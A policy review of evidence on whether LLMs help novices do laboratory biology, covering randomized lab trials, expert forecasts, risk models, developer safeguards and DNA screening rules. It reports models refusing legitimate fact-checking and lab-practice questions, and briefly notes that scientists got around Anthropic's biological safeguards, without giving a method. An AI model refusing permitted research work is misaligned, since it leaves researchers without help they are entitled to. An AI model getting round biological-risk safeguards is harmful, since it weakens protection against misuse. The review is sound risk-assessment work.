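From June to August 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that measures AI's abilities in synthetic biology, ran the largest laboratory trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The participants were 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, who worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training and a short course on using LLMs, but no instructions for the experiments, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use.

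The LLM group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with their safety filters switched off. The main outcome was completing three core tasks that together stand in for more advanced virology. Four of the 77 people in the LLM group completed all three, as did five of the 76 in the internet group. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also gives success rates for each task. The middle three are the core tasks.

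| Task | Internet only | With LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a low-risk virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The LLM group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the LLM group and 63% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, a significant difference. The LLM group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

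A group can do slightly better on individual tasks without being more likely to complete all of them. If success at each core task had been independent, only about 2% of the LLM group and 1% of the internet group would have completed all three. The actual rates were higher because the same people tended to succeed at several tasks, and because participants had to succeed with cells before they could attempt virus production. The main result therefore depends on a few unusually successful people in each group.

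### What the uncertainty allows us to conclude

People often quote a different result from this trial, a 1.42-fold improvement with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues calculated it after the trial by combining all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimates how much LLMs would help with one typical task of this kind, not with completing the whole sequence. For the three core tasks together, the same statistical model gave a 1.32-fold improvement, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

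These are credible intervals, so the true value has a 95% chance of being inside if the statistical model's assumptions are right. The range from 0.74 to 2.62 includes a fall in success of about a quarter, no effect, and a rise to more than two and a half times the baseline. The trial therefore didn't establish whether LLMs helped. Under the same assumptions, the chance that they helped at least a little is 85.5%.

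The trial gives good evidence against a very large average effect, such as a fivefold improvement, for similar novices using mid-2025 models. But novices' scores on the Virology Capabilities Test rose more than fivefold with models of the same generation. The two trials involved different people and tasks, but this contrast is the most direct evidence that gains on tests can far exceed gains in the laboratory.

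The result for the full sequence is much less certain because few people completed it. If two more people in the LLM group had succeeded, the risk ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, over four times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

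*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Only ten employees, none with laboratory experience, attempted a common procedure with harmless bacteria. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model had made no difference, luck alone would have produced a gap at least that large in its favor about a quarter of the time.

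After a second attempt, four of the five people with the model had succeeded. The paper reports that three of the five people in the internet group had succeeded, but its description of the second attempts adds up to two. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups.

Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that larger samples are the best remedy. They would rather have researchers record in detail where people get stuck and how the AI responds. While preparing the pilot, they noticed a problem that a success rate alone would not have revealed. A version of ChatGPT with video and audio often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none.

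Both laboratory trials tested models that are now old. Active Site's participants mostly used models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only in the last weeks. Newer models score much higher on the Virology Capabilities Test. No published laboratory trial appears to have tested the 2026 models, so the 2025 results are a baseline, not an estimate of what people can do now.

A METR (2026) commentary by one of the researchers on Active Site's trial recommends running such trials about every six months. Four new leading models came out during the trial, so testing each one before release would be impractical. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. METR considers the shortage of people who can organize trials a bigger obstacle than money.

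### Did the models give bad advice?

The result may have been weak because the novices lacked the manual skill to use good advice, or because the advice was wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the advice was often wrong. Their team, from SecureBio and RAND, read the LLM group's conversations and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on the DNA task. For this task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method before starting bench work, which they could do entirely on a computer.

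In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had asked for the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. That made manual work look like the main obstacle. The notebooks told a different story:

- 27 of the 60 had used the wrong pieces of DNA in their last attempt. Many had requested several pieces, only some of which were right.
- Another four had the right pieces but used the wrong method.
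- The remaining 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them did.

The success rate in the laboratory could therefore have been as high as 41%, instead of the 21% that the original count implied. The rate would probably have been lower for the other participants, since people who choose the right materials may also work more carefully there.

This doesn't show how much uplift would have increased with better advice, because Rodriguez and colleagues studied only the LLM group. The internet group had to make the same choices, and Hong and colleagues found that both groups requested the right materials at similar rates. As a rough upper estimate, if perfect advice had led all 60 people to choose correctly and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the LLM group would have completed the task. That is 32%, which is less than double the internet group's 18%.

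According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. The second improvement could matter a great deal to novices, who often don't know what to ask. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore think a new trial could show greater uplift.

That is a reasonable prediction, but a more accurate answer does not guarantee a successful experiment, because a novice still has to ask for it, believe it and carry it out. In the 2025 trial, 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image, although a picture can help a model diagnose a problem. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Newer models may also make mistakes that a check of the old ones would miss. To measure the effect, researchers need to give the new models to new participants and count how many experiments succeed.

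### Tacit knowledge, equipment and repeated testing

Skeptics argue that information was never the main obstacle. Peppin and colleagues point out that someone who wants to cause harm also needs materials, equipment and a deep understanding of laboratory work. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access. Their review covers models from 2024 and earlier, so its findings on uplift are out of date, but people with better models still need a laboratory. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) adds that success depends on many small decisions that never appear in a published method.

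Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They and their colleagues at SecureBio base the following estimates on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
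| Following a whole procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognizing common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, so basic skills can't be very rare. But most of those students had teachers, and someone working in secret might not.

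Active Site's results fit parts of both arguments. More than half the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, more than Hong and colleagues had expected for a skill students traditionally learn from a mentor. But fewer than one in five people in either group succeeded at assembling DNA or producing the virus. Participants had only eight weeks, and a more determined person could keep trying.

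The disagreement is largely about which skills a dangerous project would require. Jia and colleagues think basic skills could be enough in some cases, whereas skeptics expect expert judgment to be essential. Trials with harmless materials can show how quickly people learn a skill, but not whether a dangerous project could succeed without it.

It is also unclear how much tacit knowledge an LLM can pass on. Both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM, probably because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than from a description. Over the trial, the LLM group came to think the models had helped less, while the internet group increasingly believed LLMs would have helped them. Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology has already eroded part of the tacit knowledge barrier. If so, LLMs may continue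 this trend, especially once they can watch someone work and correct mistakes as they happen.

Neither laboratory trial tested whether LLMs help people get equipment, because the researchers supplied it. Virologists quoted by Ho and Berg say that a suitable laboratory is expensive and hard to acquire without anyone noticing. Ho and Berg counter that many people already have access to one. These people don't face the equipment barrier, and they probably have most of the basic manual skills too.

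Repeated testing is a separate obstacle, because even a skilled person with a good laboratory usually has to run an experiment, interpret the result and change the plan several times. A skeptic quoted by Ho and Berg accepts that AI can help with design but calls the move to real-world testing a significant "pinch point". An LLM can't make cells grow faster, but it could reduce the number of rounds by choosing better experiments. At three weeks per round, cutting ten rounds to five would save 15 weeks.

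Models are still weak at choosing a laboratory's next step. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a benchmark from the company Gamow Labs and not the older LAB-Bench, uses 20 real decisions from the records of laboratories working on drug discovery and genomics. Agents were given the evidence available at the time and asked what to do next. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria.

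The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge but failed to apply it, so this weakness might shrink without new biological data. The benchmark is small, and it treats the laboratory's actual choice as the right answer, so an agent could lose marks for a different choice that would have worked just as well.

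### What developers' tests measure

Developers rely heavily on tests that involve no laboratory work. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found that automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They argue that a low score on these questions is reassuring but a high score is hard to interpret, because they leave out so much of the real work.

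Outsiders also know too little about many of the other tests to interpret them. In one trial, Anthropic considered five times the internet group's score a sign of significant additional risk. The internet group scored 25%, so people with the model would have needed 125%, and Anthropic didn't say whether scores above 100% were possible. Some secrecy prevents the spread of dangerous information, but Ho and Berg doubt that this explains all the missing details. They found no published biological risk evaluations from four of the eight developers they examined.

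Ho and Berg concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that LLMs could help amateurs make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was right to strengthen its safeguards, because the tests couldn't rule out that possibility. They also warned that a laboratory trial may overstate the danger by using an easy task or supplying equipment that a malicious group would lack, or understate it because participants have less time and motivation than such a group.

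Some newer benchmarks are meant to be closer to laboratory work. OpenAI built BioBasicsBench, its benchmark of routine laboratory tasks, partly because older tests use charts and images selected for publication, which may be clearer than what scientists usually see. A model that does well on ambiguous data should be more useful in the laboratory, but these tests don't measure whether a person succeeds with the model's help.

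Test scores and real-world risk can differ partly because models may refuse questions they could answer. Turner, who has worked in and around biodefense for about 15 years, wrote a 2026 review of research on benchmarks, human trials, safeguards and policy, and asked AI agents to check its facts. Nearly every model refused at some point because of the subject. Active Site's participants used models without safety filters, so they could get help that ordinary users might not.

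Risk also depends on how many people want to cause harm and what else stops them, so even success in the laboratory does not measure it directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey connected with the Active Site trial. Forecasters associated a hypothetical finding of fivefold uplift in a future trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

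### The missing trials with experienced people

No published laboratory trial appears to have tested whether LLMs help people who already have laboratory experience. This is a serious gap, because these people may be able to use a model much more effectively than novices. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can ask more precise questions and recognize wrong answers, both of which novices found difficult. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that experts in neighboring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. For instance, a chemist moving into biology would already know how to work carefully with small samples and might mainly need information.

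Experts also have less room to improve on ordinary tasks. If 90% of them can complete a procedure without an LLM, even a perfect model can raise the success rate by a factor of only 1.11. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing tasks that very few people in the control group can complete, but for experts that means difficult or novel research. METR notes that success in such research is harder to define, that teams of experts are harder to recruit, and that research with potential for misuse needs closer oversight. It wants researchers to start piloting these trials now.

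Researchers could also measure how long experts take and how many attempts they need. Both can fall even when nearly everyone eventually succeeds, and they are directly relevant to the problem of repeated testing.

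## How accurate have forecasts been, and what should policy assume?

Forecasters greatly underestimated how quickly AI models' scores on biology tests would rise, and greatly overestimated how much the models of 2025 would help novices in the laboratory. This record is too poor to justify planning for a single rate of progress. Governments and developers can still take measures that are worthwhile at any plausible rate, and make costlier measures depend on evidence.

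### The 2025 survey of experts

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in July 2025, is the largest study so far of expert views on how LLMs might enable the use of biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 generalists with strong results in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 78% had doctorates and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

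Participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without assuming anything about LLMs' abilities and then under 13 different assumptions about what LLMs could do by early 2026. The median expert's estimate was 0.3% a year without any assumption and 1.5% if AI matched the best team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Some of the other abilities raised the estimate by a similar amount.

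Most experts expected these abilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040, and the median respondent expected the VCT result after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then compared models with five teams of virologists. OpenAI's o3 had already matched the best team by April 2025, within months of the survey. Models could probably also perform well on long written questions about biological risk, another of the abilities.

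The forecast for the VCT was therefore wrong by at least five years. Part of the error may have come from respondents not knowing how well models already performed. That would make the date wrong even if they assumed the right growth rate, so the result doesn't show how fast they thought models were improving.

### Why o3's result doesn't confirm the risk estimate

Models have met the condition, but that doesn't establish that the risk is now 1.5% a year. The experts were imagining a world in which an ability they expected after 2030 had arrived by early 2026. They may have assumed that such a world would also contain other advances, such as models that were much better at guiding laboratory work. o3 matched the virologists on the test, but those other advances may not have accompanied it.

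Another answer in the survey suggests that the exact figures are unreliable. When experts assumed that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a living virus, their median estimate was 1.25%. This was slightly lower than the 1.5% for a high score on a written test, even though making a virus is a far more direct danger.

A later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people a similar question after o3 had met the VCT condition. Their median estimate for 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the experts' original baseline. The respondents were a different group, with more generalists, and some may not have known about o3's result. Even so, forecasters as a whole did not raise their estimates as the first survey implied they would. Their estimates also varied widely, with a quarter putting the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more.

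People can't check the estimates by waiting, either. If the true risk is 1.5% a year, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 0.985¹⁰, or 86%. If it is 0.3%, the chance is 97%. Ten years without one would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower figure. Someone who started out thinking the two figures equally likely would need about 190 such years to conclude that the lower one was ten times as likely.

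Experts in the first survey also estimated how much safeguards would help. They again assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a living virus, but this time they also assumed that two measures were in place. Developers would keep the leading models' parameters private and protect the models against jailbreaks (attempts to get around their safeguards), and major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The median estimate of the risk fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, which removes about nine-tenths of the increase over the baseline. That estimate assumes both measures are fully adopted, and governments and developers have so far adopted only parts of them.

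### Predictions about laboratory work

The later survey took place before Active Site had results from its trial with novices. 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts predicted how many participants would complete all three core tasks.

| Group | Internet only | With LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Virology experts' median | 30% | 40% |
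| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' predictions fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists' were furthest from the actual success rates, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But their medians imply that LLMs would make success 1.33 times as likely, while the superforecasters' medians imply that LLMs would make it twice as likely. Hong and colleagues' statistical model of the trial later gave a 1.32-fold improvement for the core tasks, with a wide margin of error. The groups of forecasters were small, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

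Three months after the first round, 65 of the respondents answered again, knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The respondents also predicted what would happen if researchers repeated the trial with newer models. Their median forecast for the LLM group was 7% in 2026, which has not yet been tested, and 11% in 2030. Rising from the actual 5.2% in 2025 to 11% in 2030 would mean doubling about every four and a half years, whereas the odds of a correct answer on the VCT doubled in 19 months. The respondents had just overestimated the models' usefulness and may have corrected too far.

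If a repeat of the study found that half of the novices with LLMs completed the core tasks, the median forecast of the yearly risk would change to 1.3%.

### From trial results to expected deaths

The experts gave their risk estimates as single numbers, which makes it hard to see where they disagree. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, broke the problem into parts. The report comes from GovAI, a research organization that studies AI policy, and covers only epidemics started deliberately by individuals or very small groups. In simplified form, the calculation is:

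expected deaths a year = people able to make a suitable virus × share who try each year × chance that an attempt starts an epidemic × deaths in that epidemic

Righetti compared the present with a future in which AI had crossed two thresholds. AI crosses the first if a randomized trial finds that it enabled another 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus of a given complexity, and the second if a panel of experts judges AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. The table gives the central estimates, with 90% ranges in parentheses.

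| Quantity | Baseline | After AI crosses both thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make such a virus without being stopped | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

The number of capable people rises 11-fold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try than biologists with PhDs. The extra 12,000 expected deaths a year are equivalent to about $100 billion, which OpenAI's safety framework counts as severe harm. In a scenario where AI also helps discover dangerous viruses, expected deaths reach 50,000 a year.

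Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians were somewhat lower than the model's, with the chance of an epidemic rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. Righetti also worked on the 2025 expert survey, and the Forecasting Research Institute helped run the review, so the two sets of estimates are not independent and their agreement is only partly reassuring.

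The ranges are so wide that the upper end of the baseline range, 1.4%, is higher than the central estimate for the future with more capable AI. Because the formula multiplies its parts, tripling any one of them triples the result. A laboratory trial can improve the estimate of how many people could make a virus, but not of how many would want to. The model is therefore more useful for identifying disagreements than for predicting deaths.

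Researchers can at least test Righetti's first threshold. In Active Site's trial, the success rate for the core tasks was 1.4 percentage points lower with LLMs. A standard method gives a 95% confidence interval from about 10 points lower to 7 points higher, so the models of mid-2025 probably fell short of a 10-point gain. However, the core tasks were only stand-ins for more advanced work, and the participants were mostly undergraduates, while the threshold concerns graduates. The result also doesn't apply to newer models.

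### Which dated predictions have come due?

*AI and Biological Risk Forecasting Key Capability Thresholds*, a 2025 online post, estimated that models could already help experts acquire and use known biological weapons. It forecast that models would be able to help novices do the same by late 2025, help experts develop new weapons by late 2026, and help novices develop new weapons by early 2028.

The estimate for late 2026 relied partly on METR's time horizons. The post predicted that models would succeed at eight-hour software tasks 50% of the time by about April 2026 and 80% of the time by about December.

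| Prediction | Expected date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model matches the best virology team on the VCT | After 2030 | Happened by April 2025 |
| Models can help novices with known weapons | Late 2025 | Untested, because no published laboratory trial has used models this recent |
| Models complete eight-hour software tasks half the time | April 2026 | Probably happened slightly early |
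| Models complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | December 2026 | Roughly on time |
| Models can help experts develop new weapons | Late 2026 | Not established by published tests |
| Models can help novices develop new weapons | Early 2028 | Not due |

The table's entry for eight-hour tasks at 80% reliability relies on a rough conversion. GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of about 40 hours at 50% reliability. On METR's original tasks, the horizon for 80% reliability was about a fifth as long as the horizon for 50%, which would give GPT-6 Astra about eight hours.

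The software predictions were good, but that doesn't confirm the biological ones. An agent that can complete a day's programming work may still choose the wrong experiment. GPT-6.2 Astra's mixed biology results are little evidence that models crossed the next threshold when predicted.

The post's biological thresholds are also hard to score. "Support" could mean anything from explaining a textbook to correcting a decisive mistake, and two people who saw the same evidence could disagree about whether a model had provided it. Righetti's 10-point threshold is easier to check because it specifies who must succeed and how researchers would find out.

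### Acting before the danger is certain

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), although it had not established that the model needed them. *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company's policy requires these protections both when a model reaches a danger threshold and when Anthropic has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it.

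Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company began preparing these protections when its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet require them, because it expected later models to come closer to the threshold. The company based this decision on a trend, but it only needed to believe that models might soon be dangerous, so a forecaster who expected steady linear improvement could have made the same choice.

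To limit misuse, separate classifiers monitor users' questions and the model's answers, and block a narrow class of harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find weaknesses in these classifiers. Other protections, including more than 100 security controls, are meant to stop thieves from copying the model's parameters, since anyone who had them could run the model without the classifiers.

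Anthropic acknowledges that the classifiers take extra computing power, though only a moderate amount in its tests, and that they sometimes block legitimate questions. This blocking can be a big problem for biologists, since Claude Opus 4 refused nearly all the questions on one of SecureBio's tests of practical laboratory work.

According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that some people had got around its biological safeguards. Anthropic described them as working scientists and did not say they meant harm. The episode fits both main criticisms of early safeguards, that they obstruct honest researchers and that determined users can defeat them.

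Anthropic can reverse its decision to protect Claude Opus 4, and said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. A developer that publishes a model's parameters can't undo the release, because it can't recall the copies.

### Waiting for an agreed warning sign

The National Academies proposed a different approach, an "if-then" strategy. They recommended that the US Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute continuously track biological data and the abilities of AI tools. If someone collects a certain kind of dataset, officials would watch for the ability it could support and, if that ability appears, for dangerous uses. Crossing a preset threshold would trigger a risk assessment and, if necessary, protective measures.

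The main attraction of an if-then strategy is that nobody has to predict when an ability will arrive. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a commentary on the proposal, argues that restrictions based on speculation could hold back vaccines, basic research on infectious disease and the wider biotechnology industry. It cites the COVID-19 pandemic as a reminder of how quickly researchers may need to develop treatments. Under an if-then strategy, beneficial work continues until there is a concrete reason to intervene.

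The strategy depends on noticing the warning sign in time. The National Academies designed the strategy for biological AI tools, which need large datasets of a particular kind. An LLM can gain an ability from general training, so there may be no new biological dataset to notice. Companies also increasingly train on private data, which officials could track only if the companies disclosed it. As o3's result showed, a model can also pass a threshold before most experts have begun to look for it.

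Governments also need time to respond. In May 2025, a US executive order called for new rules on screening synthetic DNA. The White House issued them in November 2026, and they will take full effect in October 2027, about 29 months after the order. The table shows how much an ability would grow over those 29 months at three of the doubling times measured so far.

| Doubling time | Where researchers observed it | Growth in 29 months |
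|---|---|---|
| 19 months | Odds of a correct answer on the VCT | 2.9-fold |
| 7 months | Software time horizon, original estimate | 18-fold |
| 3.6 months | Software time horizon, latest estimate | about 270-fold |

None of these quantities measures danger directly, but they show how the right trigger depends on the growth rate. With a 19-month doubling time, a government that needed 29 months to respond would have to start when the ability reached about a third of the dangerous level. With a seven-month doubling time, it would have to start at about one-eighteenth, when many people would still consider the danger hypothetical. An if-then strategy therefore works best when officials prepare the response in advance, for example by writing emergency rules that they can activate within weeks.

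### Measures that help at any rate of progress

Some measures are useful however fast AI improves. Companies that make DNA to order can check who their customers are and whether an ordered sequence is linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. These checks protect against people whether they learned biology from a model, a textbook or a university, because they may still need physical material.

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes US screening as the product of reactive steps. It began with concerns about gene synthesis in 2002, and companies were using voluntary screening software by the mid-2000s. The *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* made screening a condition of federal research funding. On 5 November 2026, the White House replaced the framework with a stricter policy.

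NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the policy's main requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

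The policy covers only federally funded buyers. The 2025 survey estimated that safeguards would bring the risk down to 0.4%, but this assumed that major economies would make screening compulsory for companies, so the US policy alone doesn't justify that estimate. The Congressional Research Service notes that the policy places duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on AI developers. NTI wants Congress to combine two existing bills into a law that covers every supplier, partly because a future president could revise the current policy.

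Such a law has unusually broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) introduces an open letter signed by the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and by scientists, security experts and leaders of American DNA companies. Hopkins's *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) attributes the momentum to shared national security concerns, industry support and recent biosecurity incidents. US rules could also spread abroad, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market. The risks Hopkins lists include gridlock in Congress, rules that fail to keep up with technology, and regulatory capture, in which companies gain too much influence over the rules that bind them.

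Screening also takes money and staff time. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*, gives the views of three American specialists. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but says NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomes the policy but expects it to greatly increase biosafety officers' workload. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers screening only one of many necessary measures and would put more resources into vaccines and hospital preparedness.

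Gronvall's suggestions depend even less on a forecast, because they would also help in a natural pandemic. The National Academies similarly recommend networks that detect outbreaks early, and a partnership between government and industry that could quickly apply AI tools and computing power to an emergency. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) gives another reason for several layers of defense. Companies can't oversee open models that others download and modify, so even excellent safeguards on commercial models would leave a gap.

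### The costs of acting early or late

People who favor early action stress the harm that could occur before a slow government responds, while people who favor waiting stress the research that unnecessary restrictions would delay.

| | Act early | Act late |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast progress** | Safeguards are ready in time, but some legitimate work is blocked | Dangerous abilities may spread before rules apply, and developers can't recall published models |
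| **Slow progress** | Researchers face refusals, delays and paperwork for little benefit | Research continues freely, and officials can design rules from better evidence |

"Progress" here means growth in what people can do with AI. Test scores could rise quickly while the world stayed in the bottom row.

Righetti's model gives a rough way to weigh these outcomes. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model crosses both of Righetti's thresholds, and that a safeguard would prevent half of the resulting harm. The expected benefit is:

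0.05 × 0.5 × $100 billion = $2.5 billion a year

With the reviewers' lower estimates, it would be about half as much. On these assumptions, a safeguard that cost a few hundred million dollars a year would be worth having, even though it would probably be unnecessary. The calculation doesn't depend on progress being exponential, or even on the danger being likely.

By the same figures, the safeguard would prevent an expected 300 deaths a year (0.05 × 0.5 × 12,000), so a restriction that caused more than 300 deaths a year by delaying treatments would do more harm than good. A narrow filter on a commercial chatbot is unlikely to cause that many deaths, but a broad ban on AI tools for infectious disease research could.

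The 5% chance is the least well-supported number in the calculation, but better evidence could improve the estimate. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, less than a thousandth of the $2.5 billion at stake each year in this example. A government could repeat the trial with current models to learn whether they now help novices in the laboratory, which neither the forecasters nor the tests have established.
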